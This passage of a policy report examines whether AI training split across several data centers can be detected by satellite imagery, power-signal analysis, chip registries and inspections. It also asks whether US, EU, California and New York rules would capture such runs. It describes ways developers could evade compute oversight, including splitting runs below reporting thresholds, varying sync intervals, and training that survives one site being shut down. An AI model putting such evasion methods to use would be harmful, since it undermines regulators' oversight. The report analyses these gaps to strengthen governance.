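
Outsiders could still find sites of 300 to 800 megawatts and estimate their capacity, even if a developer used many of them for one run. But they could not tell from physical evidence which sites were training together, for how long, or how much computation the run used. Part of this problem also exists with a single large campus, because satellite images don't show what its chips are doing.

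### From cooling fans to chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's database of 99 sites. Epoch AI's analysts first need a lead, such as a news story or a company announcement. In an example from its *Methodology*, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

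Analysts can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land clearing starts and buildings go up. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

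Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips. If the type of chip is unknown, the analysts infer it from what the owner has recently bought, assuming a quarter of a year between sale and installation.

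Outsiders can check these estimates against permits. At Google's site in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

However, even an accurate cooling figure can lead to an inaccurate computing figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Spare cooling towers or servers that do other work could account for the difference.

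### Stargate Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates when each began operating. Land clearing started around May 31, 2024. The evidence for the later dates varies.

| Buildings | Estimated start of operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | a satellite image of a finished building, and the developer's announcement that the first phase was live |
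| 2 | December 24, 2025 | the completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | images from March, adjusted after a statement by Oracle |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | the pace of construction at the earlier buildings |

A building can look finished from above well before its chips are running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. In late April, Oracle still reported only 200 megawatts in operation, about the capacity of two buildings, so Epoch AI allowed another month for them to start operating.

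In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts. That is 103 megawatts each, the same IT power that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Epoch AI assumes that the first building holds about 50,000 chips, which works out to about 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At 8-bit precision, one of these chips has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. The building therefore has the computing capacity of about 127,000 H100s, and all eight buildings together have the capacity of about 1,019,000. A quarter of that total depends on the last two buildings, for which Oracle had given no date.

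### How accurate are the estimates?

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. In practice, Epoch AI has found much smaller errors. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model using these reference values, so they are not an independent test. For a new site, a better guide is that Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

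Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a larger error. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside.

Estimating computing capacity from power adds further uncertainty because it requires guessing which chips are installed, and a wrong guess can cause a larger error than miscounting the fans. At Omaha, the first and third buildings both have 79 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates the first building's capacity at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and the third's at 111,000 because it expects newer chips in the third.

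The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* provides an independent comparison by an analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300 megawatts. The analyst estimated the capacity of one substation at about 150 megawatts, based on the size of another, and the local utility's statements supported this estimate.

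By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%), up from about 15% at its launch in November 2025. The missing capacity is not necessarily hard to find, because the database gives priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could be missing.

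### One gigawatt at one, five or twenty sites

If a developer divided one gigawatt of power equally among 20 sites, each site would still have 50 megawatts and be large enough to recognize in satellite images.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts. They base this threshold on tests of an automated classifier, which recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. They warn that the threshold rests on this single analysis and that more effort or better intelligence might find smaller sites.

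Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing where to look. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding sites without a lead. Finding all the sites in a run spread over twenty locations would therefore take twenty leads. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because more buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

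The table compares the three cases. The ranges for combined power assume that observers have found every site and that 80% of site estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The last two columns assume GB200 chips running for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 30% utilization.

| Sites | Power per site | What observers could find | 80% range for combined power | Largest run at one site | Largest run across all sites |
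|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 MW | the site, its construction dates and approximate capacity | 710–1,400 MW | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5 | 200 MW | probably all the sites, with similar detail | about 850–1,150 MW | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 20 | 50 MW | most sites if observers have leads, but some could be missing | about 920–1,080 MW | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

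The range narrows with more sites because an estimate that is too high at one site can offset one that is too low at another. This works only if the errors are independent. If a developer builds the same design everywhere, observers could make the same mistake at every site, and the range would be as wide for 20 sites as for one. Missing four of the 20 sites would also leave 200 megawatts out of the total, however accurate the other estimates were.

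The last two columns show the effect of spreading a run over several sites. When a run has to fit on one site, the site's capacity limits how much computation the run can use. A 50-megawatt site alone could do only about half of a run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days, while twenty such sites together could do almost ten runs of that size. Observers who know the capacity of every site can still calculate an upper limit for the whole group, but they need to know which sites can work together.

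### What images leave out

Even at a single site, observers can estimate the most computation a training run could have used, but they can't tell how much it actually used. Abilene's chips, for example, could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. But from above, one large training run would look the same as thousands of small experiments or a service answering users' questions.

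Satellite images can show that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* identifies an operating building at Huawei's Horinger site partly from the colored streaks that moving fans leave in the images. Thermal images can show a building's heat, and HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details of 3.5 meters. Neither method shows which program the computers are running.

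Electricity records would give a more precise measure of how heavily a site was used than Epoch AI's general range of 60% to 80% of capacity, but outsiders rarely have them for a particular site. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) argues that even energy analysts lack the detailed data on individual facilities that they need to forecast demand. Knowing a site's total consumption would narrow the estimate of how much work the chips did, but would not show how much of that work was training and how much was inference.

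Observers may not know who uses the chips, either. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, and cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret.

Knowing the owner would narrow the possibilities but would not show which sites share a run. Epoch AI listed 13 operating Google sites in June 2026, and there are 8,178 ways to choose two or more of them. Network capacity and distance make many of these combinations unlikely, but an observer cannot tell which one is in use from satellite images alone.

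Distance is also an unreliable clue to which sites share a run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes two large projects near the Abilene site. OpenAI had planned to expand onto adjacent land, but Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe to use it for a 900-megawatt site. Just across the county line, another company is building a two-gigawatt Stargate site for OpenAI. The nearest site therefore has a different user from Abilene, and the farther one could eventually join Abilene in a run or operate separately.

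Analysts also disagree about where one site ends and another begins. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that SemiAnalysis groups several Google campuses around Columbus, Ohio, into one cluster with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of it for AI. A database that lists each campus separately would show several smaller sites. Neither way of counting shows whether Google has trained a model across the campuses.

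### Fiber and company statements

New fiber between two AI sites is one of the few visible signs that a developer might use them together. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis cites Microsoft's fiber deals, worth more than $10 billion, as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. Construction permits can reveal a cable's route, and announcements may name its customer.

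A cable between two sites shows that they can exchange data, but not that they train together. The absence of a new cable is only weak evidence that they don't, because even a synchronous run might use spare fiber in an existing cable. Low-communication training and reinforcement learning need much less capacity, so they are less likely to require new construction.

Company statements have been better evidence of joint runs. The developer or its staff revealed every publicly known case of frontier training across buildings or clusters. But a developer can leave out the distance between sites, as Google and OpenAI did, or say nothing.

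Outsiders can check a claim about construction much more easily than one about training. In April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists report. By August, the visible steel was still nearing completion. If Khazna had instead claimed to have trained a model across two finished sites, similar images could not have contradicted it.

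Images can also show when a company exceeds a permit. Aerial photographs of the first Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the permits allowed 15. The photographs were useful evidence about the site's power supply, but they did not show whether its chips were training together with chips elsewhere.

### Can power swings reveal a joint run?

A synchronous run makes a site's power use rise and fall with each step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models how these swings could disturb an electricity grid. If two sites exchange gradients at every step, their power use should rise and fall at the same pace, so comparing their electricity meter readings could in principle reveal the connection.

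Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested part of this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* by simulating a data center's power use and looking for the rhythm of a large training run. Their detector, which follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, found at least 96% of openly conducted training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. A simpler test for one fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly regular runs but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly.

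A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining evidence from successive recordings. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms in total.

The result is still far from a method that outsiders could use. It needs a meter at the facility that takes at least two readings a second, and such readings are not public. The researchers had no recordings from a real data center and had to design their own model of inference. Other regular loads, including some kinds of inference, could also trigger the detector.

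The simulated training cycles lasted roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. Steps in Meta's test on 98,000 chips took about 20 seconds, so the detector might need to search for much slower cycles. *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) gives a wider range, with swings every 2 to 30 seconds.

Most importantly, the test covered only one facility, so it did not show whether sites can be linked. *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* notes that grid operators lack tools to track power swings that occur together at several locations. Even closely matching swings might not prove a joint run, since *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) also attributes such patterns to shared scheduling and cooling constraints. Sites using low-communication training would not need to keep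 the same rhythm.

Measurements taken closer to the chips can reveal more about the workload, but they require access to the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, relies on current sensors attached to a single Nvidia H200.

### Does spreading make AI development harder to track?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee computing power, think the danger is overstated. They told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations. They argued that each site would still be too large to keep secret, and that others could observe the construction needed to connect the sites with fiber.

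The argument about size is strong for sites of 300 to 800 megawatts, which are also conspicuous because of their substations and power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants with similar power needs. The argument about fiber is weaker, because existing cables may be enough to connect the sites.

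According to the Federation of American Scientists report, Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for determining the number and type of chips or their power use. Epoch AI has since shown that analysts can make useful estimates of capacity by combining images with other evidence, but Heim and Pilz's doubts still apply to what the chips are doing.

Kryś and colleagues disagree and argue that distributed and decentralized training both make runs harder to detect. One of their concerns is that someone could split a run into smaller jobs at several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own part. Satellite images would show all the data centers involved but would not reveal the run. Tracing it would require customer or network records from more than one provider.

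The two sides are partly answering different questions. Heim and Pilz mainly ask whether governments can identify the companies and facilities capable of frontier training, while Kryś and colleagues also ask whether anyone would recognize a particular run. Outsiders could easily find a developer with five 200-megawatt sites and still have no physical evidence that it had used all five to train one model.

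Detecting the sites themselves becomes a serious problem at much smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous capabilities require less computation, the search for unknown facilities will fail before other forms of oversight. Their threshold is 10 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt run would have to be split equally among more than 100 sites for each to fall below it. Volunteers' machines, such as those that trained Covenant-72B, are already far below the threshold, but runs on such machines are still much smaller than frontier runs.

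## Which reporting rules and records would capture such a run?

Laws based on the total computation used to train a model cover a multi-site run like any other. The EU and California have such laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. A rule based only on the chips in one data center can miss such a run, as a US reporting rule from 2023 sometimes would have.

The weakness of the laws on total computation is that regulators depend on the developer's own figures. Neither the EU's guidelines nor California's law requires a developer to list the sites it used. To check the figures, regulators would need other records, such as training logs or a chip registry.

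### Clusters in a single data center

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report the location and computing power of any large cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Its interim definition of such a cluster was "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter," connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second and theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

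The GB200 racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would reach that speed with about 54 megawatts of total power. Sites of 300 to 800 megawatts would have been far above the threshold, so the order would have required each one to be reported even if a developer used several for one run. The reports would not have shown which sites were training together, because the rule concerned a cluster's capacity rather than its use.

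Smaller sites could have escaped the reporting requirement. If a developer divided one gigawatt among twenty 50-megawatt sites, each could perform about 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just below the threshold. Together they would have about 18 times the threshold capacity, but the developer would not have had to report any of them as a cluster. Connecting the sites with a fast link would not have changed this. Internet2's link between two data centers is 576 times as fast as the order required, but the machines it connects are 300 km apart, so they would not have counted as one cluster.

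The order did not define "datacenter", which matters even for a multi-building run. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s in five neighboring buildings can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The cluster is above the threshold if the five buildings count as one data center. If they count as five, each can perform only about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and none is reportable.

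The Commerce Department could have closed these gaps, since the order required it to write its own definition and update it regularly. But the problem is more general. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modeling study, concludes that facility registration alone could miss distributed training.

A rule can avoid the gap by counting connected chips together. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, covers groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, including chips at different locations that are networked to work together. This threshold is about 1/6,000 of the order's. A participant in the Covenant-72B run, with eight B200 chips, would have been near the limit alone and well above it when counted with the others. With such a low threshold, governments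 would have to register a very large number of small clusters and find the owners who failed to register.

### Laws that count the whole run

Executive Order 14110 also required companies training a potentially dangerous model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, wherever the machines were.

However, the order combined the two tests for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies report these customers' large training runs. Until the department set its own conditions, a run qualified only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster that met the single-data-center definition. A foreign customer that rented several clusters below the threshold could have stayed outside the rule, no matter how large the clusters were in total.

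The EU's AI Act has no such condition. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually its developer, must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

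*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the duration in seconds, *H* the peak FLOP per second of each chip and *U* the utilization. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The formula does not include location, so chips at a second site increase *N*.

The guidelines also cover low-communication training, because when a developer averages the parameters of several models, the computation used to train all of them counts toward the total.

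Computation used to generate training data also counts, even if the developer discards the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning appear to fall under this rule. Counting only the updates in INTELLECT-2 would have captured a fifth of the total computation.

A developer can leave some computation out of a model's official total, such as experiments that only taught its researchers how to train better. When a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, the developer can also leave out the computation used to train the larger model. That could keep the smaller model's total low, although the larger model would have its own total.

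Having one company start a run and another finish it doesn't seem to avoid the rule either. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second continues from the finished parameters with another 9 × 10²⁴. Each company has stayed below the threshold, but the guidelines count the computation behind any existing parameters that a developer builds on, so the second company's model has a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

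When many parties train a model together, the European Commission decides case by case who counts as the provider. It is usually the group's coordinator, and sometimes the group itself. This approach works for a project like Covenant-72B, which had identifiable organizers and in any case used only about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would work less well for a future run with no coordinator.

The law applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It would generally not cover a company that trained a model abroad and never offered it in the EU, directly or as part of another product. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They set August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement with fines.

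California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The text has no condition about sites, and it covers a developer as soon as it begins training, if it intends to use that much computation.

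New York's RAISE Act follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of the act covered a model only if the computation also cost more than $100 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A developer could therefore train at two sites in Ohio and still have duties in New York if it offered the model there. The strictest duties fall on large developers, which New York now identifies by revenue instead of computation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

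### A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at two sites

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days, using GB200 racks at 8-bit precision and 30% utilization. The run needs about 357 racks, or 25,700 chips, with a combined peak of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and total power of about 70 megawatts. If the company divides the run evenly between two sites, each site has 35 megawatts and does 10²⁶ FLOP. The table covers the case where the company offers the model in the EU, California and New York.

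| Rule | What it counts | Run at one site | Run at two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | peak speed in one data center, from 10²⁰ per second | reportable | not reportable, at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ per site |
| Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | total computation above 10²⁶ | reportable | reportable |
| EU AI Act | total computation above 10²⁵ | company must notify the Commission | same |
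| California SB 53 | total computation above 10²⁶ | covered | covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | total computation above 10²⁶ | covered | covered |

Whether the cluster rule would have covered the run depends on how fast the company trains. At one site, the run would need a reportable cluster if it took 77 days or less. Divided between two sites, it would need reportable clusters only if it took 39 days or less. A run longer than 77 days would not have been covered even at a single site, because the rule's threshold was for computing speed rather than total computation.

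Under the EU's rules, the company should estimate its total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold. The run would pass that threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, after three days. Even if someone wrongly counted each site as a separate run, each would reach ten times the threshold. In California, the same mistake would leave both sites outside the law, because each accounts for exactly 10²⁶ FLOP and the law applies only above that amount.

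California's law is less clear if two unrelated companies each run one site. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. The joint model would qualify as a frontier model. But the definition has no rule for counting shared work, so each company could argue that it was not a frontier developer because it used only half the computation.

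Neither law would require the company to tell the public that the run used two sites. The notification to the European Commission should state the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and describe how the company estimated it. The company might mention its sites in that description, but the guidelines don't require it to. In California, the report that a company publishes with a new model includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to state the amount of computation or where the chips were.

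### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run into smaller jobs to avoid government oversight. "Structuring" comes from banking, where it means making several small deposits to avoid the report that one large deposit would trigger. A developer might rent chips from ten cloud companies and train a copy of the model at each. If the run above were split this way, each company would see a job of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of California's threshold.

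Under the cluster rule in Executive Order 14110, a developer that split a run across many small sites would have had nothing to report and would have broken no law. Under a rule on total computation, the ten jobs still add up to one run that the developer must report, although splitting it can help the developer hide a violation from regulators.

To detect the run, a cloud company could look at how much data a customer's chips send and to which internet addresses. In the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter model merged every 500 steps, each site would send about 810 gigabytes every 2.8 hours. A single cloud company might mistake that for a routine backup. If several companies compared their records, they could see that the same customer, or the same group of addresses, was receiving similar amounts at similar times.

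A developer could make the pattern harder to recognize. INTELLECT-1 merged its copies only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could vary such intervals. Compression would also shrink the transfers. The researchers think low-communication methods have made structuring much more feasible, but they don't know how likely anyone is to attempt it.

Cloud companies would also need to know who their customers were. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign resellers of American cloud services, including records of customers' names, payment methods and internet addresses. These records could show that accounts at several companies belonged to the same person. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to address the risk.

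Heim and Pilz are more optimistic. They told Transformer that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' chip use and network traffic, and that a government program for sharing this data could expose a run split among several companies. The two positions are compatible, since the data may well exist but can reveal a split run only if somebody has the authority to combine it.

### Can a government stop the run?

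Some proposals for managing AI risk depend on governments being able to shut down a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized training could weaken this ability. Even when a model's parameters are public, running it at scale usually requires specialized chips in large data centers, which authorities can find and switch off. Authorities would have no obvious point at which to intervene in a network of volunteers' machines with no central coordinator. If some machines left, the network could reorganize and accept replacements.

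That argument concerns runs with many independent contributors. It has little bearing on a company with two sites, because a government that can give the company a binding order can stop both sites at once.

Cutting the power to one site is a less reliable way to stop the run. In a conventional synchronous run, the other site would soon stop too. But developers are building systems that keep training after a failure, such as Meta's system for 100,000 chips and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. These could keep training through a government shutdown as they would through any other outage. If the run used data parallelism between the sites, the second site would also still have a complete copy of the model. If the sites were in different countries, stopping the run completely would require both governments to act or the company to comply.

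### Training logs and audits

A developer's own logs are the most direct evidence of a multi-site run. They can show which chips a job used, when each site joined, how long the training steps took and how often the sites exchanged data. Developers already keep much of this information to find faults and restart interrupted runs, but outsiders can see it only if the developer shares it voluntarily or is legally required to.

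The EU's guidelines come closest to requiring a usable record. Under them, providers are expected to document how they estimated their training computation, what they assumed and how uncertain the result is. Providers may use any method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. For the example above, the true total could then be anywhere from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An outside auditor could compare the logs with other records, such as those of electricity use. At full power, each site in the example would use about 50 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. If the company reported only 10²⁶ FLOP, the auditor would find that the logs accounted for half the electricity used at the two sites. This check works only if the auditor knows about both sites, because the records at one data center could be consistent and still omit half of the run.

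California does not require such audits. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. The racks in the example would cost about $1 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so a $1 million fine would be a weak deterrent on its own.

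By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model meets the definition. This review could lead to better records of computation, or to a threshold based on something easier to observe.

### Chip registries and location checks

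A chip registry would record who owned each advanced chip and, if owners kept it current, where the chip was. Unlike satellite images, it would give the exact number and type of chips. Spreading a run over more sites would do little to defeat it, because an owner with 25,700 chips would have the same registered total whether it kept them at one site or twenty. Regulators could calculate the largest run the owner could do with all its chips, but the registry would not show which chips were training together.

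A comprehensive chip registry would require manufacturers, sellers and owners to take part. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government could easily track the chip purchases of large technology companies, even if they spread the chips across many data centers. Rented chips are harder to track because the user and the owner are different companies, so a registry would need to be combined with cloud companies' customer records. Sellers have their own records, but a comprehensive registry remains a proposal. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would enforce limits on training mainly by tracking chips and checking what they are used for.

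Location verification could help keep a registry accurate. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away, or about 100 km if the signal went through fiber. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

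Such a test could show that a company's chips were in both Wisconsin and Georgia. Distinguishing two of Google's campuses 24 km apart would be hard, because that distance changes the round-trip time by only about a quarter of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Even a perfect test would not show whether the chips were working on the same model.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location verification for advanced chips sold abroad, to prevent smuggling. Verification would help find chips that had left their declared country, but it would reveal nothing about a run at two sites within the United States.

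### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors inside a building could count the chips, examine the network and measure how much traffic went to other sites. If the law allowed it, they could also test whether two sites were training together by asking the operator to disconnect the link between them. In an ordinary synchronous run, both sites would stop making progress within seconds. With low-communication training, both might continue for hours, so inspectors would need to watch for longer or read the logs.

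Inspectors at one site could find that it was exchanging data with another, but they would need access to the second site to measure the whole run. Getting that access is simple if the same company operates both sites in the same country, but harder if a cloud company owns one of them or another government has authority over it. SB 53's reporting provisions rely on what developers publish and submit, and do not include routine inspections of data centers.

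Employees can know things about a run that can't be learned from any single building. An engineer who worked on a run would know how many sites it used and whether the company had left some of them out of its estimate. In California, SB 53 already protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or violations. But a run at two sites is legal, so an employee would have something to report only if the company had broken a rule or created a serious danger.

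Legislators removed contractors from the protection while revising the bill, according to the California Legislature. This matters for multi-site runs because contractors may build the fiber link, maintain the network or run a rented data center, and some could know that two sites were connected when few of the developer's own employees did.

These methods would work better together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. A company that falsified its logs would still have to deceive the monitoring devices and keep its employees silent. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.
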